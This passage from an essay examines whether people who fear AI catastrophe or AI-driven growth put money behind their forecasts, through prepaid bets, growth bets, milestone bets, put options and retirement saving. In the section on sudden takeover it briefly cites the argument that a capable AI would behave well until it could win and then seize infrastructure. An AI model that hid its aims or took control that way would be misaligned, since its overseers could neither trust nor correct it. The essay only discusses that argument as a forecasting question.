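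A prepaid bet therefore reveals most about the beliefs of someone who has run out of cheap credit. Colbourn said he was in that position because banks would not lend to him without a stable income, even though he had substantial assets. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he could lose his collateral.

Those terms were still cheaper than Grilo's. At 10% a year, a debt of €10,000 grows to about €14,200 in 3.67 years, and at 15% to about €16,700. Under the bet, the borrower, if he survives, will pay Grilo at least €20,000. But a lender who holds cryptocurrency as security can sell it when the price falls, and Grilo asked for no security. Avoiding that risk may have been worth paying more, for reasons unrelated to extinction.

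### Locked-up money and default

A pessimist who intends to repay has to hold money in reserve and cannot spend it before the extinction they expect. Suppose someone has €20,000 in savings and wants to give €10,000 to PauseAI. They could give it from their savings, or accept Grilo's bet and keep all their savings for the repayment.

| | Giving from savings | Taking the bet |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI receives now | €10,000 | €10,000 |
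| Savings left to invest | €10,000 | €20,000 |
| Left over in 2028 if savings earn 5% a year after inflation | About €12,000 | About €3,900 |
| Left over in 2028 if savings triple after inflation | €30,000 | €40,000 |

If everyone dies before 2028, the two choices have done the same amount of good. If people survive, the bet leaves the pessimist poorer unless their savings have more than doubled. Neither comparison depends on how likely the pessimist thinks extinction is. One critic in the thread therefore argued that a bet on doom "can't possibly be good for you", except for people who plan to spend everything before the debt is due or who are really betting on high investment returns.

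Colbourn fitted the second exception. He expected his high-risk investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, to return more than 200% if people survived. He also planned to keep about half his money for the long term anyway, because he thought there was about a 50% chance of getting that far. Both answers are reasonable, but an expected return that high makes the bet attractive even to a bold investor who doesn't fear AI.

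The pessimist can avoid locking up money by spending everything and repaying out of later wages, but then the pessimist might default. Participants in *Betting on bad futures* recognized this problem. If Alice believes the world will end next year, she will spend all she has, and Bob will not lend to her because he knows this. Alice could offer her house as collateral and keep living in it, but she could also mortgage it instead, and then she would not need Bob.

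Grilo expected to earn 5% a year after inflation on his shares, so €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000 by the time Colbourn had to pay. The bet was worth making if he could expect to receive at least 60% of the €20,000, and he expected 90%. He thought a person who had made the bet for altruistic reasons was more likely to pay. But another commenter argued that an altruist who really thought the world was almost certainly doomed would be crazy not to spend the repayment money on preventing that and deal with the damage to their reputation afterwards. Colbourn answered that this kind of attitude, burning the commons for short-term gain, had created the danger.

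The risk of default also weakens the bet as a test of belief. If the pessimist thinks there is only a probability q that they will pay when the time comes, the threshold becomes

p = 1 − X × (1 + r)^T / (q × Y)

For Colbourn's bet at 5% interest, the threshold is 40% if he is certain to pay and 34% if q is 90%. If q is 60%, the threshold falls to about zero, so even someone with no fear of extinction could accept. Better enforcement would fix this, but the participants found it hard to arrange. Someone who had consulted a lawyer told Colbourn that a contract secured on his house probably would not hold up. He could have put money in escrow with a trusted third party, but that would have locked it up again.

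Colbourn also bet for publicity. He wanted to show that he was serious and to challenge people who dismissed the danger to risk money too. He had offered to bet up to $250,000, and would have preferred an opponent who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible over a fellow effective altruist. Several readers offered to bet against him, one for a six-figure sum, although some of them were worried about AI themselves.

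The bet is some evidence of belief even if the bettor wanted publicity. Someone who gave extinction no credence would have expected to lose about €6,700 in 2024 money, which is a lot to pay for publicity alone. But PauseAI received the €10,000, and a committed campaigner might gladly pay that much for a donation and a widely read argument. Caplan's bets are weaker evidence because they involve much smaller sums. Someone with little or no belief in the forecast could risk $500 for a mention on his blog.

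### Growth bets that both sides can collect

People who disagree about an AI boom can make an ordinary bet, because both sides expect to be alive to collect. In August 2026, the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033.

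The comparison with the previous peak excludes rebounds from deep recessions. Another clause restricts "per person" to human beings, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population. The wager consists of three bets, each at odds of 4 to 1. Moll stakes $40,000 against MacAskill's $10,000, and in each of the other two bets Ho stakes $100,000 against an opponent's $25,000. The stakes rise with consumer prices, and nobody pays in advance, so the parties rely on one another's reputations.

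MacAskill risks $10,000 to win $40,000. If a dollar is worth the same to him with or without a boom, he breaks even at a credence of 20%, since 0.2 × 40,000 = 0.8 × 10,000. If a dollar is worth half as much in a boom, the condition from the previous section becomes

[p / (1 − p)] × 1/2 = 10,000 / 40,000

so p / (1 − p) = 1/2 and p is one third. His break-even credence has risen from 20% to 33%, and he could sincerely forecast a 30% chance of a boom and refuse the bet.

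Moll's threshold changes in the same way. If money is worth the same to him in every future, he should accept only if he thinks a boom is less than 20% likely. If a dollar is worth half as much to him in a boom, losing $40,000 then would matter less, and he should accept at anything below 33%. Two people could even make this bet while agreeing on the odds. If both put the chance of a boom at 25%, but only Moll would value a dollar less in one, each would expect to gain. MacAskill has arranged for any winnings to go to a charity, so their value depends on what that charity could do with $40,000 in a boom, not on how rich he is.

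The 20% threshold is also conditional on people surviving to settle the bet. If MacAskill thought there was a 20% chance that AI would kill everyone before then, he would need only a 16% overall chance of winning, which is 20% of the remaining 80%.

An earlier pair of bettors tried to correct for the falling value of money. In 2023, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett bet Caplan that world output would exceed its previous yearly peak by 30% in some year before 2043. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the stakes as $2,000 of his money against $500 of Barnett's, with both sums growing as if invested in the S&P 500 share index since July 2023. Caplan's reason was that if Barnett is right, $2,000 will be a trivial sum by the time the bet is settled.

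Suppose a boom would halve the value of a dollar to Barnett but make shares worth twice as much as they would be without it. He would then win eight dollars for every dollar he risked, each worth half as much to him, so his break-even credence would return to 20%. The correction is exact only if share prices rise in proportion as money loses its value, and nobody knows whether they will. It is still better than adjusting for consumer prices, which preserves what the prize can buy but doesn't account for how much richer the winner has become.

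Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, expects AI to change the economy dramatically but isn't sure in which direction. Caplan gives the terms of their bet in his post *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling in 20 years takes average growth of about 7% a year, which is well below the 15% in Moll's bet but far above the world economy's average growth over any 20-year period on record.

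At odds of 5 to 1, Karnofsky breaks even at a credence of about 17% if money keeps its value. Including both extremes partly protects the bet against the problem with booms, because a dollar is probably worth more than usual after a collapse. If a dollar is worth half as much in a feast and twice as much in a famine, and Karnofsky thinks the two are equally likely, he breaks even at about 14%. If he thinks a feast is nine times as likely as a famine, he breaks even at about 24%.

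If either man dies before the bet is settled, neither pays, though a backup judge will still name a winner. Human extinction would technically count as a famine, but Karnofsky could not collect on it. Caplan himself judges whether either condition has plausibly been met, which he called humbling.

Bets on growth measure beliefs about the economy, which can differ from beliefs about AI. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already under way. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. Over 15 years, income doubles at 4.7% annual growth and increases tenfold at 16.6%. For growth to reach double digits, they argue, firms would have to automate quickly across the whole economy, people would have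 to keep spending on the things that AI makes cheap, and someone would have to buy all the extra output.

Someone who expects AGI by 2030 could therefore join Moll's side without contradicting themselves, so joining it would not amount to admitting long timelines. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, Alex Tabarrok, who likes to call a bet a tax on bullshit, wrote that he did not think either side was bluffing and that he would side with Moll.

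### The 2022 offer to people with short timelines

Another way to keep the prize useful is to bet on early signs of AGI. In April 2022, a post on LessWrong put the chance above 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded by offering to bet up to $1,000 against the idea. They listed seven milestones:

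- a score above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI models
- above 90% on a set of competition mathematics problems
- above 80% on a set of competition programming problems
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run costing $1 billion, or using more than 10^30 calculations
- a robot that can load and empty a dishwasher about as fast as a person, without breaking anything
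- a Tesla that drives itself with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

They would win if no more than one of these milestones happened by the deadline. A person with short timelines could bet at even odds on a deadline of 1 January 2026, or risk three dollars to win one on a deadline of 1 January 2030. To expect a profit, that person had to think the chance of at least two milestones happening in time was above 50% for the first bet and above 75% for the second.

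Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 deadline. Barnett conceded to both in March 2023, and Besiroglu followed in December, two years before the earlier deadline. Barnett did not think he had lost yet, but he was sure enough he would lose to concede early. He had found that the mathematics test was much easier than he had assumed, with about 80% of its problems needing no real insight, and he came to regard nearly all the milestones as badly chosen, with the exception of the dishwasher one.

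Barnett wrote in a retrospective that he was surprised more people had not wanted to bet. One reader suggested that this might be evidence about "actual beliefs vs talked about beliefs". In hindsight, the offer was close to free money, and dozens or perhaps hundreds of forum members with short timelines had seen it.

That is probably the best evidence for the challengers among all these bets, because the winners would be paid while they could still use the money. But it is weaker than it looks. Barnett and Besiroglu had offered only $1,000 in total, which the two bets used up. At least one more reader offered to bet on 2030, and another proposed to take Barnett and Besiroglu's side for larger sums. Barnett's explanation was that few people had realised how easy the tests were, and he had not checked them himself.

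Several people also explained at the time why they were declining. One said that a person who puts the danger at 30% has no obvious reason to accept a bet worth taking only above 75%, even if the milestones are easier to reach than AGI. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that the milestones were so much easier that their probability should be far higher. Another reader complained that someone who set aside $1,500 until 2030 would gain 33% at best. That is less than 4% a year, which is below what they could expect from an index fund, and they would not have the money during the years when it might matter most.

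Helm-Burger said his goal was to convince people that he took his beliefs seriously, not to make money. He said the amount would not change how he lived, and that he was betting on frightening progress by 2030, not on the end of the world.

The outcome changed Barnett's forecast less than some readers thought it should. He moved his estimate for AI radically transforming human life from about 2070 to 2047, but no earlier, because he still expected regulation, war or other setbacks to cause delays. He had also thought from the start that he would probably lose the 2030 bet. The odds were 3 to 1 in his favour, so he could expect to profit if his chance of winning was above 25%, and his offer did not imply a confident forecast.

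### Lermen's proposal to bet on protective policies

In 2026, Simon Lermen proposed on LessWrong that people who fear extinction should bet on policies that would make it less likely. For example, they could bet that the United States will halt data centre construction before 2030, or that it will sign a serious agreement with China on advanced AI. They would lose money if the policy fails, when they expect to die sooner, and win money if it passes, when they expect to live longer and can use it.

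Suppose a ticket costs 10 cents and pays $1 if Congress passes an AI moratorium. A woman thinks a moratorium is 8% likely, and expects an 80% chance of survival with one and 40% without. If money is useless to her unless she survives, her expected gain is 0.08 × 90 × 0.8 = 5.8 cents and her expected loss is 0.92 × 10 × 0.4 = 3.7 cents. She should buy the ticket even though she thinks it is overpriced. A trader who also put the chance at 8% but did not fear AI would refuse.

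This gives a pessimist a coherent reason to bet, as Lermen intended, and the opponent only has to disagree about the odds in Congress, not be optimistic about AI. But the bet is an incomplete measure of belief. The woman's decision depends on the ratio between her chances of survival with and without the moratorium, which is 2. She would pay the same price if she put those chances at 20% and 10%. An observer who knew how likely she thought the moratorium was could work out that she expects it to double her chance of survival, but not whether she puts the risk of extinction without it at 60% or 90%.

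Some of the replies questioned whether money would be worth more if the policy passed. One commenter, who was thinking of money for reducing the danger, drew a curve of its usefulness that peaked where decent policies pass or narrowly fail. More money would achieve little if excellent policies passed, because the problem would be solved, and it couldn't help if nothing came close to passing. A bettor would struggle to know which side of the peak they were on. Lermen answered that he had meant the value of money to its owner, who could still buy things with it. Another commenter replied that even this might fall, because good policy could lead to a safe superintelligence that made almost everything abundant.

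Betting on legislation also affects people's incentives. A campaigner who stakes $100 on a moratorium has a new reason to work for it, but also offers a $100 reward to anyone who can block it. The stake could have paid for campaigning, but is tied up until the bet is settled. And if many frightened people buy tickets on the moratorium at prices above their own estimates of its chances, the market price becomes a worse guide to whether it will pass.

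Other readers rejected the exercise. One doubted that any bet would change the challengers' minds about AI or about the people who fear it. Another relayed an argument that people who feared nuclear war during the Cold War seldom rearranged their finances to match, and that few would call them hypocrites for it.

One reader preferred to bet on smaller disasters, and offered to wager that AI will cause more than 0.001 deaths per 100,000 people by 2050. That is about 80 deaths among eight billion people, so a person could expect to win without thinking that AI threatens humanity.

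## Short positions and put options

In a prepaid bet, the opponent has to trust the pessimist to repay. Cowen's market test doesn't require this trust, because anyone with a brokerage account can buy a put from a stranger through an exchange, paying at the start and owing nothing afterwards.

Cowen used this test before he applied it to AI. In a Bloomberg column excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *But are you short the market?* (2022), he told Americans who feared that their country was collapsing to buy market puts every year until one paid off. He contrasted them with Argentines, many of whom expect little from their economy and go to the trouble of opening dollar accounts abroad. Some American pessimists told him that the death of democracy would not hurt share prices. He called this view consistent but wrong, and concluded that very few Americans were truly pessimistic.

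The Argentine comparison works because dollars keep their value when the peso collapses, and the saver is still alive to spend them. The main dispute is whether puts can protect someone who fears AI in the same way.

### Cowen's list and his plan

Cowen's 2024 post on Marginal Revolution lists ten answers he had heard from people worried about AI. Some said they did not know how to short the market, or that amateurs should not try. Some pointed to the money they had made on Nvidia. One asked whether the stock market had predicted Hitler. Others said they did not know when the end would come, that an AGI would hide its intentions until it was too late to trade, or that money is no use if the world is ending.

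He called all ten "first-order wrong", meaning that a better defence might exist but nobody had offered it. He rebutted only one in the list itself, telling people who asked why they should have to gamble that a short position would be a hedge for anyone with their views. He left readers to rebut the rest and suggested they ask an AI model for help. He said he had never heard anyone promise to study finance until they found a workable trade, or say that AI would soon be good enough to find one for them. He described only one pessimist, the blogger Aella, as "in essence" short.

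In an addendum, Cowen wrote that his argument requires only that the end of the world be bad for prices at some point, namely when people recognise that doom might be coming. He said it does not require borrowed money or a strong belief in efficient markets.

In posts from August 2026, Cowen lays out a plan for an investor to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts with strike prices far below the market price. He expects alarming stages before a disaster, and the investor would sell the puts at one of them. If no disaster comes, he writes on Marginal Revolution, the investor can think of the premiums as a mistaken insurance policy.

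### What a put costs and what it pays

In *Some Favorable News on Cannabis Rescheduling*, Kass (2026) reported shorting SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, at $773.14 a share on 12 August. Suppose an investor wanted a one-year put on that fund with a fixed price of $540, about 30% lower.

The put's cost depends on how far traders expect prices to swing. TheStreet Pro's *Monday's After-Hours Advancers and Decliners* (2026) gave the VIX, an index of expected swings over the next month, as 15.85 on 24 August, or roughly 16% a year. At that figure, the Black–Scholes option-pricing formula gives about 40 cents a share, leaving out interest and dividends. A buyer would probably pay more, because sellers charge extra for protection against a crash. If they price the put as though swings would be 28% a year, it costs about $8.50 a share.

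At $8.50 a share, $5,000 buys puts on about 588 shares, enough to protect a holding worth $455,000. An investor who holds the puts until they expire would receive the following amounts.

| Fall in the fund's price | Payout per share | Multiple of the premium | Payout on $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0 | 0 | $0 |
| 35% | $37 | 4 | $22,000 |
| 50% | $153 | 18 | $90,000 |
| 70% | $308 | 36 | $181,000 |
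| 100% | $540 | 64 | $318,000 |

Ordinary bad news causes much smaller falls than these. When the economist Laurence Kotlikoff warned in November that AI was about to bring down the stock market, in *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?* (2026), the Nasdaq index had fallen only 8% from its October peak. If other investors become frightened enough to bid up the price of a put, its holder can sell it for a profit before shares have fallen by 30%. But if shares fell slowly, by 15% a year, one put after another could expire worthless.

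An investor who is ten years early spends $50,000 to $100,000 on puts. At 5% a year after inflation, the same money would have grown to between $66,000 and $132,000. But if the fund halves in the tenth year, an investor who spent $5,000 a year receives $90,000, more than the $66,000 given up. On these figures, that investor could wait about 12 years for a halving and still come out ahead.

Historically, buying puts lost money on average. Broadie, Chernov and Johannes cite a 2003 study by Oleg Bondarenko in which puts with strike prices far below the market price lost an average of 95% of their value per month. Selling puts was profitable. Cboe's *White Paper Shows Volatility Risk Premium Facilitated Higher Risk-Adjusted Returns* summarises a later paper by Bondarenko, covering 1986 to 2018, in which an index that sold puts every month earned more for its risk. Cboe also publishes an index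 that follows a version of Cowen's plan, holding the S&P 500 and buying a put each month with a strike price 5% below the market.

More recent evidence is more favorable to Cowen. *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium* (Dew-Becker and Giglio, 2025) compares the returns on index options with what their exposure to the market would predict. Buyers did much worse than predicted in the earlier decades, but since about 2010 the difference has been indistinguishable from zero. Dew-Becker and Giglio think puts used to be expensive because the dealers who sold them carried concentrated risk and charged for it. Puts still lose money on average while shares rise, but buying them now costs a shareholder about as much as owning somewhat fewer shares. Many of the options in the study had strike prices much closer to the market price than Cowen's would, so puts with strike prices far below the market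 may still be overpriced.

### What must hold for the hedge to pay

A put on an AI disaster pays only if four things happen:

1. The disaster comes with warning, so investors become alarmed while there is still time to sell the put.
2. Share prices fall. They might not, if AI companies are earning enormous profits while the danger grows.
3. The seller pays. A clearing house collects security from sellers to guarantee this, but a crisis that shut down banks or exchanges could still delay or prevent payment.
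4. The money is still useful, which means that the buyer has time to spend it and something to spend it on.

Suppose a woman puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% over the next ten years. She expects warning in half of those cases, and expects prices to fall in half of the cases with warning. For the moment, suppose also that the seller certainly pays and that a dollar keeps its usual value. The chance of a payout in any one year is then

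0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.005

or 0.5%. If the put pays out only in an AI catastrophe, it must return 1 / 0.005 = 200 times its premium for her to break even.

The put in the table cannot do that, because it returns at most 64 times its premium, and only if every company in the index becomes worthless. A put that lets her sell at half today's level might cost $1.70, assuming swings of 35% a year, and would return 200 times its premium only if the market fell by about 94%. Puts that last a month can return much larger multiples, but she would have to buy twelve a year. If only one paid off, returning 600 times its cost, she would make 50 times what she spent that year.

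In 2020 the investor Bill Ackman feared that the new coronavirus would damage the economy, so his firm, Pershing Square, bought credit default swaps, which gain value when investors become more worried that companies will not repay their debts. The firm told its investors that its possible loss was limited and its possible gain many times larger. According to CIO's *Ackman Scored $2.6 Billion on Bond Bets as Markets Sank*, it paid about $27 million and had taken in $2.6 billion by 23 March. That is 96 times the cost, about half the multiple the woman needs, and Ackman bought the swaps only shortly before the crash.

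Dropping the two simplifying assumptions can raise or lower the figure. If the seller has a 10% chance of failing to pay, and a dollar in the crisis is worth half as much to her as usual, she needs a payout of 200 / (0.9 × 0.5), or about 444, times her premium. If she would instead lose her job in the crisis, making a dollar worth twice as much to her as usual, she needs about 111 times her premium, with the same chance of nonpayment.

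### Smaller AI crises

The figure of 200 is unfair to Cowen's plan in one respect, because a put pays out in a crash from any cause. If its price fairly reflects the risk of wars, recessions and bursting bubbles, a shareholder already gets protection worth roughly what it costs, and the payout from an AI crash that other traders have not allowed for is extra. The woman with a 20% forecast should therefore want at least a few puts, though her expected gain is small. If the market halves when the warning comes, her $5,000 buys an extra expected payout of about $450 a year (0.005 × $90,000).

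The gain is much larger if AI is likely to cause lesser crises that people survive. Cowen's example, on Marginal Revolution, is cyberattacks that cost an extra $100 billion. He thinks worried people dismiss such troubles as too mundane. Cyberattacks, a failed bank or a military scare over AI would leave the exchanges working and the winners alive, so all four conditions could easily hold.

Suppose the woman adds a 2% or 5% chance each year of a lesser AI crisis that also halves share prices.

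| What she expects from AI | Chance of a payout each year | Multiple needed if the put pays only in AI crashes | Extra expected payout on $5,000 of fairly priced puts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe only | 0.5% | 200 | $450 |
| Catastrophe, and a 2% yearly chance of a lesser crisis | 2.5% | 40 | $2,250 |
| Catastrophe, and a 5% yearly chance of a lesser crisis | 5.5% | 18 | $5,000 |

In the last row, the put's expected payout from AI crashes alone covers its price. Cowen's plan should therefore appeal to someone who tells audiences that AI will probably cause an economic disaster within a decade, that most people will survive it, and that investors are ignoring the danger. If that person owns shares and has never considered puts, Cowen has good reason to wonder how firmly they believe their forecast. His criticism is much weaker against someone who expects years of rising profits and then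 a sudden end, since that person may be giving up only a few hundred dollars a year in expected gains.

The lesser crisis would have to be large for the woman's puts to pay. A loss of $100 billion is about a third of 1% of the roughly $30 trillion the American economy produces each year, and it would not cut share prices by 30% unless it frightened investors about something worse. She could cover smaller falls by buying puts with a strike price closer to the market price, but they cost more and would also pay in many ordinary downturns.

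Puts also attract people who don't fear AI. Kass was shorting the same index the month Cowen issued his challenge, and TheStreet Pro, which publishes his column, was comparing investors' optimism to that of early 2000, just before the dot-com crash. A trader who thinks AI is an overpriced fad could hold the same portfolio that Cowen wants from someone who expects AI to kill everyone.

### Boom as the likely case, death as the tail

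Chivers objected that a short would be ruinous in a boom and useless after extinction. Cowen's answer about the boom is sound, because a put limits the loss. An investor who shorts 100 shares of the fund at $773 loses about $155,000 if the price triples. With a put on the same 100 shares, the investor loses $850, and the rest of the portfolio gains from the boom.

Cowen answers the extinction objection by saying that many or almost all of the bad scenarios pass through a period of "great worry and catastrophe" in which the investor can sell. Chivers describes a boom and then sudden death, with no such period in between, and a put would pay only during that period. So the two may agree about finance but disagree about how an AI disaster would unfold.

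The portfolio model in *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* supports Chivers on his own assumptions. In the model, an investor divides savings among a safe bond, a risky AI share and a risky non-AI share. An investor who expects to die soon cares less about the future and so spends more now, but divides the remaining savings in the same proportions as everyone else.

A simpler version with a single share fund shows why. A standard formula for the fraction of savings to keep in shares is

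(expected return above the safe rate) / (risk aversion × variance of returns)

If shares earn 5% a year more than bonds, their returns have a standard deviation of 16%, and the investor's risk aversion is 3 (a moderate figure), the investor should hold 0.05 / (3 × 0.16²), or about 65%, of their wealth in shares. The formula doesn't include the chance of dying, so an investor who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone each year, without affecting prices first, should still hold 65%.

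Fear of a crash that people survive has a very different effect. If the investor sees a 3% chance each year that AI will halve share prices, the expected return above the safe rate drops from 5% to 3.5% and the variance rises to about 0.033. The fraction in shares falls to about 35%. The investor would want a short position only if they thought the chance of a halving was above 10% a year, because shares would then be expected to earn less than bonds.

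Cowen also counts "implicit" shorts, so an investor who has cut shares from 65% to 35% of their savings might satisfy him. An outsider would have trouble recognising this as a short, because many cautious people with no opinion about AI keep about a third of their savings in shares.

### Buying AI shares instead

Yglesias heard bullish tips from people worried about AI safety, including taking a job at Anthropic for the share-based pay. He did not do this, but says it would have paid off well. He concedes that it matters mathematically whether someone puts extinction at 5% or 85%, but argues that for anyone outside professional finance, the worried side and the optimists are saying the same thing. He finds it a little embarrassing for the worried side that its portfolio looks so much like an optimist's.

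*My simple AGI investment & insurance strategy*, posted in March 2024, is an example of this advice. It describes putting a sizeable share of the writer's money into call options, which give the right to buy an index fund at a fixed price, in this case 30% or 40% above the market price. The writer reasons that a gradual arrival of AGI, or even the expectation of one, would raise the whole market sharply, and that option sellers underestimate the chance of this.

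Cowen objects that long positions prove little, and he is right about ordinary shares. Someone who bought Nvidia expecting AGI made the same profit as someone who bought it on a relative's recommendation.

Call options with a fixed price far above the market are stronger evidence that the buyer expects a boom. Suppose the index stands at 100 and a call with a fixed price of 135 costs $2. If the index is at 130 when the call expires, an ordinary shareholder has gained 30% but the buyer of the call has lost the full $2. If it is at 170, the call pays $35. A person who spends heavily on such calls is risking that money on the boom forecast, but the purchase doesn't show whether they expect extinction.

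Cowen's standard is also hard to apply to puts. If Dew-Becker and Giglio are right that index puts have recently been fairly priced, a shareholder can buy them and still earn a normal return for the risk, even if their fears about AI are baseless. By Cowen's reasoning about shares, the purchase would then prove little, although fair prices also make it harder for someone who expects a crash to explain why they own no puts. If puts are overpriced, as they were for decades, buying them would be better evidence of belief, but sincere people would have a better excuse for not buying them.

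### Sudden takeover and uncertain timing

Cowen writes on Marginal Revolution that he often hears the objection that AI would control all infrastructure before any human began to worry. He answers that anyone who raises this objection is already worried, and that other people will notice too as cyberattacks multiply and become public.

That is a good reply to someone who expects a series of visible accidents. It is weaker against someone whose fear rests on the argument that a capable AI would behave well until it could win, because then there may be no accidents for the public to notice. They can also point out that the argument has been in print for years, and that most investors either haven't read it or have read it without selling anything. They may be wrong about AI, but they can expect other people to stay unconvinced without thinking of themselves as an oracle.

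Cowen adds that if the world ends suddenly, an investor who bought the puts with savings has lost nothing, because they would have died with the savings unspent. But the investor does lose something if they would otherwise have spent the money on a long holiday or given it to a campaign for AI regulation. Most of the cost also falls in the futures without a catastrophe, where they will miss the $66,000.

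Cowen also answers several practical objections, some of which he attributes to the podcast host Rob Wiblin. Some people say they don't know which companies to short, and Cowen replies that the danger they have in mind must not be very systemic. They could also buy a put on a whole index, which doesn't require choosing companies. Others say that markets are bad at pricing distant risks, and Cowen replies that the puts must then be cheap. But a cheap put makes money only if other traders correct their mistake before it expires, and a buyer who keeps renewing it loses the premium every year that the market ignores the danger.

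He also denies that uncertain timing requires a ten-year option. Renewing the put each year is better in a boom. Suppose the fund doubles from $773 to $1,546 and then halves. A ten-year put bought at the start, with a fixed price of $540, pays nothing. A put bought at the peak, with a fixed price 30% below the market, or $1,082, pays $309 a share.

Some investors would rather buy a fund that gains when expected volatility rises, but these funds are much worse suited to a long wait. They hold VIX futures, which expire and have to be replaced. In calm periods, later-dated contracts usually cost more than those about to expire, so the fund keeps paying more for new contracts than it gets for the old ones. A fund that loses 4% a month this way has less than a tenth of its value after five years. Cowen recommends puts, which also lose their value in calm years, but the investor can decide in advance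 how much to spend.

Cowen says AGI will guide anyone who finds all this too complicated. A good AI adviser could certainly explain options and place the order. It would be less help in making money from the trade, because everyone else would have the same adviser, and if it could spot the danger, their trades would already have pushed up the price of puts.

### Why other traders must agree in time

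Someone who correctly predicts that AI will kill everyone can still lose money on put options. Suppose a trader knows this will happen on 1 January 2031 and buys puts every year until then. If other investors stay calm until New Year's Eve, share prices stay high, every put expires worthless, and the trader loses the money spent on them.

A short position that anticipates human extinction pays only if other investors come to expect extinction before it happens, because afterwards nobody is left to trade. With ordinary disasters, a trader can wait for the event itself to move prices. Someone who discovers that a company is faking its accounts can short the shares and collect when the fraud comes out and the price falls. The traders who bet against American mortgages before 2008 were paid because homeowners stopped repaying and other investors could see it. Ackman was paid because the virus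 spread, investors reacted, and his firm was still in business to collect.

A trader who buys puts needs two forecasts: how likely extinction is, and how likely other investors are to panic while there is still time to profit. Suppose one trader is certain that AI will kill everyone within five years but sees only a 10% chance of a panic beforehand. Another sees a 10% chance of extinction in that time but is certain that a panic would come before it. Both see a 10% chance of a payout over five years, or about 2% a year, so they have the same reason to buy puts, even though the first thinks extinction is ten times as likely.

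Professional investors face the same difficulty. A fund manager who shorts the market because she fears human extinction won't be alive to collect if it happens, and she will probably lose clients if it doesn't. She can profit only by guessing when other managers will start to sell, which depends in turn on their guesses about when managers like her will sell.

Cowen thinks that people who seriously consider shorting will start to treat market prices as a test of their predictions, and he says that those predictions get "basically zero support" from prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish make a similar argument from low interest rates, which they read as a sign that investors do not expect AGI soon. High share prices are evidence that investors do not expect a crash, but they are poor evidence about a disaster that investors would not see coming, since nobody could have made money by pricing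 it in.

In *AI 155*, a 2026 instalment of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that when investors catch on to something he already knew about AI, the market moves the wrong way half the time. He concludes that even someone who can see the future will struggle to do better than owning the companies that are going to make a lot of money.

Still, prices can fall because of a frightening story well before the events in it. Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* names the fictional 2028 memo about AI layoffs as one catalyst of a sell-off in 2026. Citrini Research, which published the memo on Substack, called it a scenario, not a forecast. The sell-off supports Cowen's claim that investors can take fright early. But the readers who sold were worried about the profits of software, accounting and legal firms, and they expected to survive and be able to spend the money they saved by selling.

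## Saving for a future that may not arrive

Anyone can stop saving, whatever other investors believe, whereas a put option pays only if those investors become afraid before it expires. A few people who expect AGI soon say they have stopped saving, as some people who feared nuclear war did before them.

### What some forecasters say they do

According to Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article for *The Atlantic*, Soares said a year before the podcast that he puts nothing into a 401(k) because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Similarly, Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, told Wong that he expects machines to do everything by the time he could draw on a pension, if people are still here.

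In October 2026 the podcast's host asked Soares whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years. Soares agreed that it looked more likely than not that "we don't have a decade" (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). His idle Google account is weak evidence of this belief, because he left the company in 2014 and American workers generally can't keep paying into a former employer's plan. His broader statement that he does not save for retirement is better evidence, although he could be spending the money, giving it away or earning less at a nonprofit.

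Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI, and his wife Sharon told Marketplace (2023) that they were not saving for their two children to go to college. Sharon said they would take an extra, very expensive holiday that year. They had dropped one large future expense, but that doesn't mean they expected to have no future.

Elon Musk said in January 2026 that saving for retirement would become irrelevant because AI would give everyone a "universal high income". He was predicting a boom, though Fortune (2026) reports that he also warned of social unrest and a crisis of meaning. Business Insider's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* asked newsletter readers about the idea, and nearly all of the roughly 200 who answered rejected it. Because these readers doubted Musk's forecast, their answers don't show whether people who believe it would stop saving.

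LessWrong is a better place to ask, because many people there have short timelines. In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, Annapurna (2026) asked members in November whether they had stopped saving, cut their working hours or brought forward things they had always wanted to do. Only two people replied, and both argued against saving less. One was trying to be more careful with money because they expected life to get strange. Two replies are too few to count as a survey, but they raise the question of what a consistent forecaster would do.

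### A yearly risk of death as extra impatience

The standard model comes from *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965). It multiplies the value of spending at each future date by the chance of being alive to enjoy it.

Suppose the risk of extinction is h per year. The chance of surviving t years is then e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. People are also impatient, and prefer enjoyment now to the same enjoyment later. If ρ is their yearly rate of impatience, enjoyment t years away counts for e^(−ρt) as much as enjoyment today. Multiplying the two gives

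e^(−ht) × e^(−ρt) = e^(−(ρ + h)t)

The two rates add up, so someone with 3% impatience and a 5% yearly risk of extinction makes the same plan as someone with 8% impatience who expects no extinction.

The best plan has spending grow at a yearly rate of

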